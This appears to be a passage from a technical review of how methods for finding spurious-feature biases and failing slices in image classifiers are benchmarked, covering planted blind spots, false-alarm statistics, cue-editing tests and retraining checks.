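All 1,235 cases use trained classifiers, which can develop failures that nobody planted. To avoid this, Eyuboglu and colleagues made another 1,603 cases with the simulated classifiers they used to compare embeddings. A simulated classifier draws each prediction at random, with probabilities that depend only on the image's class and whether the image belongs to the slice.

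For photographs, the simulated classifier is right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it. If 100 of 1,000 photographs belong to the slice, the classifier makes about 60 errors inside it and 225 outside it, so the slice accounts for only 21% of the errors. The other errors are scattered at random and are unlikely to form a second recognisable group.

Methods often scored higher on the simulated classifiers than on the trained ones. This may be partly because they no longer lost credit for finding failures other than the planted bias. The simulated gap of 35 percentage points is also larger than many real ones, and random errors are easier to ignore than those of a real classifier, which tend to involve similar images. The simulated cases are best for comparing methods under controlled conditions, while the trained ones give a better idea of how a method would do in practice.

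### SpotCheck's synthetic images

SpotCheck, a test from the PlaneSpot team, uses real networks but images so simple that the team can list everything that varies. Each image has a white or grey background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles or text. The objects can be large or small, blue or orange, and plain or striped. The network has to decide whether the image contains a square.

SpotCheck calls a failing slice a blind spot. Each network has one to three blind spots, each a combination of five to seven features, such as a small orange square on a grey background without text. Most features have two equally likely values, so a blind spot defined by five features covers about one image in 32, and one defined by seven covers about one in 128.

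To plant a blind spot, the team gave every training image in it the wrong label. They also tried less drastic methods on 50 sets of blind spots:

| Method of planting | Sets that the network learned |
|---|---|
| All labels in the blind spot wrong | 50 of 50 |
| Half of the labels randomly flipped | 36 of 50 |
| 30% of the labels randomly flipped | 5 of 50 |
| Blind spot left out of training | 0 of 50 |

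In the last row, the networks still recognised squares in combinations they had never seen, which shows how hard it can be to plant a failure. SpotCheck's networks fail because they learned wrong labels, so the test doesn't directly measure how well a method finds reliance on a spurious feature. The team leaves open whether blind spots planted this way differ from those that arise naturally.

SpotCheck also has a stricter score than precision-at-10. A proposed slice belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of the slice's images come from that blind spot. A method discovers a blind spot if the proposed slices that belong to it cover, together, enough of the blind spot's images. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots discovered, and the false discovery rate is the share of proposed slices that belong to no blind spot.

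The coverage requirement addresses a problem with Domino's published examples. In three of them, the true slices were people with glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people, but Domino returned men with glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. These slices can have perfect precision, yet a developer might wrongly conclude that the classifier is biased by gender.

The team repeated the test on photographs from COCO and OpenImages with somewhat looser requirements. These are the discovery rates, including those of Barlow, an older method that fits a decision tree to the features of an adversarially trained network:

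| Method | Synthetic images | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 61% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 56% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 57% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% | 39% |

All the methods did worse on photographs, despite the looser requirements. The team warns against treating the synthetic scores as a guide to success on real images. PlaneSpot did best in all three tests, but its developers also designed the tests, and its lead over Domino on OpenImages is within the margin of error.

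### What makes a failure hard to find

SpotCheck independently varied the number of blind spots and the number of features defining each one to measure their separate effects. When a network had more blind spots, all four methods found a smaller share of them, and a larger share of the methods' proposals were false. Blind spots defined by more features are rarer, and every method except Spotlight had more trouble with them.

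The results also depended on the kind of feature that defined the blind spot. All the methods had trouble when a blind spot depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. PlaneSpot and the Spotlight, which use the classifier's own embedding, were less sensitive to the kind of feature than Domino and Barlow, which use embeddings from outside it.

PlaneSpot often merged several blind spots into one slice, and this was a common reason for failure in all four methods. When Domino missed a blind spot, an average of 36% of that blind spot's images were in merged slices. For PlaneSpot, the figure was 57%.

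The COCO test confirmed the effects of number and specificity, but only after the team changed the test's design. They trained 90 networks on photographs with planted failures such as "elephants with people", and 65 learned all the intended failures. The networks failed to learn some kinds more often than others, which made the two effects hard to separate. The team therefore ran separate comparisons, varying one factor at a time. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a network had one broad failure, such as on all zebras, but worse when there were several.

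Settings also made a large difference. In tuning runs, Domino discovered 48% of the blind spots when the weight on labels and predictions (γ) was 5, 72% when it was 10, and 60% when it was 20. The Spotlight discovered 88% when the minimum region size was 1% or 2% of the images, but only 48% or 49% when it was 0.5% or 4%. The team could choose the best settings because they knew which blind spots had been planted. A developer looking for an unknown bias can't do this, so published scores may be higher than the developer should expect.

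### A 2026 reproducibility study

Finding a bias is often just the first step in correcting a classifier, so another way to test a discovery method is to use its output in the correction. Delzer and Bender reran five correction methods, most of which need group labels. They tried the ones that need them with the true labels and with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. SpRAy was the only discovery method they tested.

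The five correction methods work as follows:

- DFR retrains only the final layer, on equal numbers of images from every group.
- Group DRO trains the whole network with extra weight on groups that have a high loss.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that matches the spurious feature and removes it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.
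- CFKD alters images until the prediction changes and asks a teacher whether the class really changed. If it didn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

The conditions were deliberately difficult. Most of the datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the spurious feature matched the class in up to 98% of cases. The rarest groups had eight training and two validation images each. In the fifth dataset, which contained microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, a follicle's size naturally correlated with its stage of growth.

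SpRAy worked well only when the spurious feature was simple:

| Task | Spurious feature | SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | almost all correct |
| Smiling | opacity of a watermark | usable in one of two versions, but poor for rare groups |
| Tumour in a tissue sample | colour cast from the hospital | usable in one of two versions |
| Growth stage of a follicle | size of the follicle | 63% to 97% correct, depending on the group |
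| Blond hair | gender | unusable |

In the usable version of the smiling task, SpRAy assigned 30 faces to one rare group, but only six belonged there. Every face in this task had a watermark and only its opacity varied, whereas the copyright tag that SpRAy had found in the horse photographs was either present or absent.

Even the usable labels required much more human work than the description of SpRAy suggests. Automatic clustering almost never gave good groups, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps on a plane and outlined the groups by hand. They tried many settings and network layers, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature would have reached the same result. They also couldn't judge the settings from individual heatmaps, because clear heatmaps sometimes gave poor groups and unclear ones sometimes gave good groups.

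The next table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups in each dataset, then over the five dataset versions with usable SpRAy labels. Without correction, this average was 63.7%.

| Correction method | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | 85.0% | no group labels needed |

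With true labels, nearly all the corrections improved on the original classifier, and CFKD did best in six of the nine dataset versions. It even helped with gender in the hair-colour task, where the other methods achieved little. But the comparison favoured CFKD because its teacher was a network trained on data without the planted bias. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so another team still needs to confirm its results. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images that the network had already memorised, although its developers recommend using new ones.

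Choosing the best version of a corrected network was unreliable. With only two validation images in a rare group, one lucky prediction changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. When SpRAy's labels for those images were also wrong, the choice could be little better than random. On the follicles, the version of RR-ClArC chosen with SpRAy labels was less accurate than the uncorrected classifier (68.8% vs. 72.5%).

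### One method, very different scores

Domino appears in more of these comparisons than any other method, and its precision-at-10 varies enormously:

| Test | Domino's precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.00, 0.90 or 0.53, depending on the team |
| CelebA hair colour | 0.90 or 0.87 |
| Correlation slices from Domino's public test cases | 0.36 |
| NICO++ with a 95% correlation | 0.27 or 0.24 |
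| Image regions, in the RaVL tests | 0.17 (random order: 0.21) |

Domino likely scores low on regions because it was designed for whole images. On NICO++, its default of 25 slices is fewer than the 30 bias-conflicting slices it has to find, which may partly explain its low score there.

The three Waterbirds scores come from the same dataset, but the tests aren't directly comparable. One difference is how many slices a method may propose. Konforti and colleagues, who reported the score of 0.53, used the silhouette score to choose from 2 to 20 slices for Domino. Yenamandra and colleagues allowed 36 slices per class for their own method, FACTS.

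A method that proposes more slices can score higher by chance, because precision-at-10 counts only the best match for each true slice. Suppose a true slice makes up a sixth of its class, as it would in NICO++ if all six contexts were equally common. Ten images chosen at random from the class would have a precision of 0.17 on average. But if a method proposed 36 random sets of ten, the best of them would average about 0.44. FACTS scored 0.62 on the hardest version of NICO++, which is well above 0.44, though by a smaller margin than over 0.17. A fair test should give every method the same number of proposals and include random proposals as a baseline.

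Waterbirds and CelebA no longer separate the best methods, because FACTS (in the ViG-Bias comparison), ConceptScope and GH-ESD have all reached 100% on both. They can still expose a weak method, but a perfect score on them is weak evidence that a method can handle several biases. On NICO++, the best published scores are still around 70% to 75%.

### What planted biases leave out

Most of these tests plant one bias at a time. The cases from Eyuboglu and colleagues usually have a single planted slice, and Delzer and Bender used one spurious feature per dataset. Real classifiers may have several biases, and the SpotCheck paper found that this makes each one harder to discover. It also cites evidence that correcting one failure often makes others worse, so a developer who fixes the biases they found may worsen one they missed.

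Tests with planted biases also leave out weak ones, because researchers discard classifiers that didn't learn the planted link strongly enough. Eyuboglu and colleagues required a gap of ten percentage points in accuracy, and the COCO test required a gap of 20 points in recall. A known real bias can be fairly small, such as the gap of about 0.03 in AUC for chest drains in MedCLIP. A method's success on large planted gaps doesn't show whether it would find one this small.

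Researchers usually plant biases they can label or draw. This favours cues with ordinary names, such as glasses or water, and gives an advantage to methods that use CLIP or captions. The PlaneSpot team couldn't plant texture-based failures in COCO because it has no texture labels. Few tests would therefore show whether a method can find an odd camera artefact or a pattern that nobody has thought to describe.

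Finally, a method can score poorly when it finds a real cue that nobody planted. In the tissue samples, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar covering part of some of them. The bar appeared in only one class, but the researchers were looking for the hospital's colour cast. In the hair-colour task, SpRAy often grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. Both may have been genuine biases, but Delzer and Bender couldn't score them without labels.

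Simulated classifiers and SpotCheck's simple images largely avoid this problem, but they are less realistic. The benchmark from Zhang and colleagues also avoids the problem because it has no errors outside its labelled slices.

Even a known failure may be described wrongly. Earlier researchers had found that an ImageNet network relied on people's hands to recognise tench, a fish often photographed in an angler's arms, so the expected blind spot was tench without people. When the PlaneSpot team examined the network's embeddings, they saw that it did about as well on tench in nets as on tench held by people, but worse on tench under water. They confirmed the underwater result with new pictures from the web. A method that returned only underwater tench would have described the failure more accurately than the expected blind spot did, but it could have lost points for covering too little of that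 blind spot.

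## Confirming a suspected bias

In a test with a planted bias, researchers know what the bias is, but a developer examining a real classifier has only a suspicious group of images and perhaps a phrase describing it. The classifier may have done poorly on that group by chance, and even if it didn't, the phrase may name something that doesn't affect its predictions.

### Ruling out chance

A search through hundreds of small groups will turn up some with many errors by chance. If a network is 92% accurate overall, UDIS has an accuracy cut-off of about 61%, so it lists a cluster of five images when the network misclassifies just two of them.

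Suppose the network has an independent 8% chance of getting each image wrong. The number of errors in a random group of *n* images then follows the binomial distribution:

P(*k* errors) = C(*n*, *k*) × 0.08^*k* × 0.92^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of *n*. For a group of five, the chance of no errors is 0.92⁵ = 0.659, and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.08 × 0.92⁴ = 0.287. That leaves 0.054 for two or more. The risk falls quickly as the groups get larger:

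| Images in the group | Errors needed to fall below 61% | Chance for one random group | Expected false alarms in 500 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5.4% | 27 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.6% | 3 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.009% | 0.04 |

These figures are only a guide, because real clusters are not random groups. Methods such as Domino and the Spotlight use the errors to form their groups, which makes false alarms more likely because images misclassified by chance are gathered together. A high error rate on the images used for the search is therefore weak evidence of bias.

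The remedy is to divide the images at random, search for groups in one half, and measure those groups' error rates in the other. If each of the 27 false alarms were tested on five new images, one or two would probably fail again. With ten new images each, probably none would.

This requires a rule for assigning new images to the existing groups. The rule must not depend on whether the classifier got the new image right, or it would select errors a second time. Achara and colleagues assigned held-out images using only the heatmaps, and repeated the random division five times so that their result did not depend on one favorable split. The drawback of dividing the images is that each half contains fewer of any rare kind.

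A developer who can't spare half the images can require stronger evidence for each group. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compared three ways of doing this for a tool that searches tables of records, such as census data. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 500 groups, it would miss many real failures, because a 5% risk becomes 0.01% per group. A group of five would then count only if the network got all five images wrong, and a group of ten only if it got at least six wrong.

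The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported groups. Alpha-investing tests the groups in order and relaxes the threshold after each significant result, which helps if the most likely problems come first. None of the three corrects for using the same errors both to form the groups and to test them.

### Testing the description on new images

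Developers usually act on a description of a group of images, such as "trains in snow", and the description can be wrong even if the group is real. Zhang and colleagues point out that a high error rate can result from noisy grouping or from a vision-language model wrongly matching images to the description. A developer should therefore collect images that fit the description, whether or not the classifier gets them right, and measure the classifier's accuracy on them.

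In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used this check to measure how often people's descriptions are correct. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs, planted no bias in it, and recruited 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs of an object, such as a train, a giraffe or broccoli, with the network's errors marked. Four sets came from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, and four were random selections of the network's errors. For each set, the student described the kind of photograph on which the network seemed to do worse and marked the photographs that fit the description.

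This produced 180 hypotheses. To check each one, the researchers had CLIP rank photographs of the object by their similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on these than on typical photographs of the object. They left out 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs.

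| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference in correctness between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The photographs used to check the hypotheses also seem to have come from the test set that the two methods had searched. If so, the errors in a slice could count as evidence for the hypothesis based on it, and fewer hypotheses might hold on new images.

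The students had no easy way to tell which of their hypotheses were wrong. Hypotheses that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors. If a network misses one in ten trains in snow, a slice of those missed trains looks coherent even though the network recognizes the other nine.

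People also interpreted the same photographs differently. Three students described each slice. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. A team could use such disagreements as a list of hypotheses to test. The researchers also suggest showing people examples that contradict their hypothesis, since most tools retrieve only examples similar to those that support it.

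If a developer has too few photographs that fit a description, an image generator can supply more. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes a program called SAIA that automates this test. A language model proposes a cue, such as an educational setting for teddy bears. A second copy of the model writes prompts for teddy bears in educational settings and elsewhere, and an image generator turns the prompts into images. SAIA then compares the detector's scores for the two sets. In the teddy bear example, images of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis.

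The team tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with planted biases. In each, one network detected an object and another lowered the score if a chosen attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, was missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores better after each round of revision. However, some improvement was expected, because the measure of success was similar to the one SAIA used to decide whether to revise. GPT-4 rated SAIA's descriptions closer to the planted attribute than those of simpler methods only about 60% of the time, even for strong biases.

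SAIA also had trouble with some combinations of attributes. It found both attributes in four of the five models that responded only when both were present, but in just one of the five that responded to either.

SAIA found that CLIP scored teachers higher when they were in classrooms and that the YOLOv8 detector scored pedestrians higher when they were at crosswalks. These results don't prove that the classroom or the crosswalk raised the scores, because separately generated images can differ in other ways. For example, a generator might give teachers in classrooms different clothes.

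### Changing the suspected cue

A real gap in accuracy can have a cause other than the suspected feature. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate by day and 50% accurate at night, and snow has no effect on it. If 80% of the snowy photographs but only 20% of the others were taken at night, the classifier will be 58% accurate on snowy photographs and 82% accurate on the rest. The gap would appear again in held-out data and in newly collected photographs, but removing the snow from a picture would not change the classifier's prediction. The accuracy gaps that RaVL found for shop signs could also have another cause.

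A more direct test changes the cue in an image and leaves everything else the same. Removing the cue shows whether the prediction for that image depends on it, and inserting it into other images shows whether it can cause a wrong prediction. Both tests confirmed that the classifier relied on the copyright tag in the horse photographs. For cues that are harder to cut and paste, such as make-up or a fringe, *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses an image generator to add or remove one attribute at a time and records how the classifier's score changes.

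The edit itself can also affect the prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of an image pushes predictions towards unrelated classes. In one example from the paper, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the image shows a flatworm. Whichever parts the researchers removed, a ResNet-50 predicted a wrong class such as "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of missing squares. A vision transformer kept its original prediction or predicted a reasonable alternative. A transformer can leave out the missing patches, as in the token tests described earlier.

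Transformers have the same problem if patches are blacked out instead of removed. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer correctly classified as "tumour". When they blacked out irrelevant areas, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. If one of those areas had contained a suspected spurious feature, a developer could have wrongly concluded that the transformer relied on it.

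To measure the problem, they black out random areas in many images and compare the predicted classes before and after:

missingness bias = Σ_c *q*_c log(*q*_c / *p*_c)

Here *p*_c is the share of original images the network assigns to class *c*, and *q*_c is the share of blacked-out images it assigns to that class. If the shares stay the same, the value is zero. If a network labels half the original scans "healthy" but 90% of the blacked-out ones, the value is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

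Sridhar and colleagues correct for this by adding a small linear layer after the network's class scores. They train the layer to make the prediction for an image with random areas blacked out match the prediction for the original, and recommend a separate layer for each amount of blacking out. A developer testing a suspected cue should also black out random areas when training the layer, because training it on images without the cue could remove the effect the developer wants to measure.

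Another safeguard is to cover an equally large area elsewhere in the image as a control. This area should also have a similar shape because, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, removing random pixels can confuse a network more than removing them in an orderly way. The masking tests by Achara and colleagues may have had this problem, since their control covered 32 random cells of a 16 × 16 grid. If the cells chosen from the shortcut maps were closer together, the scattered control may have done extra damage and made covering the shortcut areas look harmless by comparison. The team calls these tests inconclusive because the covered images differ from those the networks learned from.

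### Edits to gender-bias benchmarks

The same questions arise when the suspected bias concerns a social group. Men and women tend to appear in photographs with different objects and backgrounds, so a model that reacts to the surroundings can seem to react to gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in four photo collections that researchers use to measure gender bias.

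The first test measured how much the surroundings reveal about a person's gender. A simple network given only a list of the objects in a photograph predicted the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the dataset. With only the background, accuracy was 58% to 66%. Brightness alone gave near-chance accuracy in three of the four datasets.

The team then measured bias in vision-language models by asking questions such as "Is this person selfish?" The gap is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. They repeated the measurement after blacking out some objects, blurring the background, or changing the colours or brightness. These are some of the results for the mildest edits, with the gaps in percentage points:

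| Model and collection | Edit | Original gap | New gap | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | background blurred | −1.13 | −3.01 | 166% |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | background blurred | 0.65 | 1.32 | 104% |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 10% of objects blacked out | 0.65 | 0.92 | 41% |
| InternVL-2.5, MIAP | 10% of objects blacked out | 0.83 | 0.42 | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5, FACET | brightness changed | −1.62 | −1.61 | 1% |

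The relative changes are large partly because the original gaps were small, but they can still alter how models rank. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when the team blacked out objects. Such edits also caused changes of up to 51% in a measure of how unevenly CLIP models retrieve pictures of men and women.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks measure reactions to spurious features instead of gender bias. The results show that objects and backgrounds affect the measurement, but not how much of the original gap they caused. Blurring the background widened the first two gaps in the table, so the backgrounds had not simply inflated those gaps.

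The blur and the black patches may also have affected the results themselves. The team's theoretical argument assumes that an edit preserves the overall mix of backgrounds or objects, and neither of these edits does. The brightness changes were much milder, so they are a weak control. The team avoided image generators because these can introduce gender stereotypes and change several things at once. People could still identify the gender in at least 99.5% of a sample of edited photographs, but this doesn't show that the edits looked natural to the models. Showing men and women in front of the same set of real backgrounds would be a more direct test.

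The team recommends reporting how much each bias score changes under such edits. They would have more confidence in a model with a gap of 0.05 that changes by 10% than in one with a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They also suggest a combined score:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × relative change)

With α = 1, however, the two models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the second still looks less biased. The ranking depends on α and reverses only if α is above 2.

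### What retraining can show

A developer can also retrain the classifier with extra weight on the discovered group. If worst-group accuracy rises, the group probably contained useful images, but the developer may still have misidentified the bias. For example, Just Train Twice, which Marani and colleagues used for comparison, retrains a network with extra weight on the images it misclassified. This can improve accuracy on those images without anyone identifying what they have in common.

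Retraining can succeed even if most of the images in the group were put there by mistake. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurred every training image in Waterbirds and flagged those for which a trained network changed its prediction. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images (36.6%) showed birds on the unusual background. But when Kumar retrained the network with flagged and unflagged images of each class equally represented, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Retraining with the true groups raised it to 85.8%. The flagged images included 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds, and giving extra weight to ordinary images does little harm. Kumar reports only one run on one dataset.

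*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) describes a method that was competitive with DFR without using group labels, which DFR requires.

Less accurate group labels can even give a better result. In the smiling task Delzer and Bender used, retraining with Group DRO gave an average accuracy over the four groups of 59.6% with SpRAy's labels and 56.3% with the true ones, although most of the faces SpRAy had assigned to one rare group didn't belong there. The researchers attribute such results to the tiny validation set.

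A failed attempt to correct a suspected bias doesn't disprove it either. In the hair-colour task, Group DRO with the true gender labels raised this average only from 72.7% to 73.0%, although the planted bias was real.

Worst-group accuracy is also a noisy measure because a group may rank worst by chance. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) studied this in text models by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test data. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the worst group remained the worst in fewer than half of the samples. Dividing a test set into more groups also meant that fewer improvements in worst-group accuracy were large enough to detect. A developer should therefore choose the group before retraining and label enough test images to measure its accuracy reliably.

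A fair test also needs comparisons. *Explaining in Diffusion* added its edited faces to the training data, and an age classifier's accuracy rose from 68% to 96% with edited fringes. To check whether the fringes were responsible, one could train another network on the same number of faces with an unrelated feature edited. For a discovered group of images, one could train one network with extra weight on that group, a second with extra weight on a random group of the same size and mix of classes, and a third with extra weight on all the misclassified images. If the discovered group gives the largest gain, and editing the suspected cue changes fewer predictions than before retraining, the classifier has probably come to rely less on that cue.
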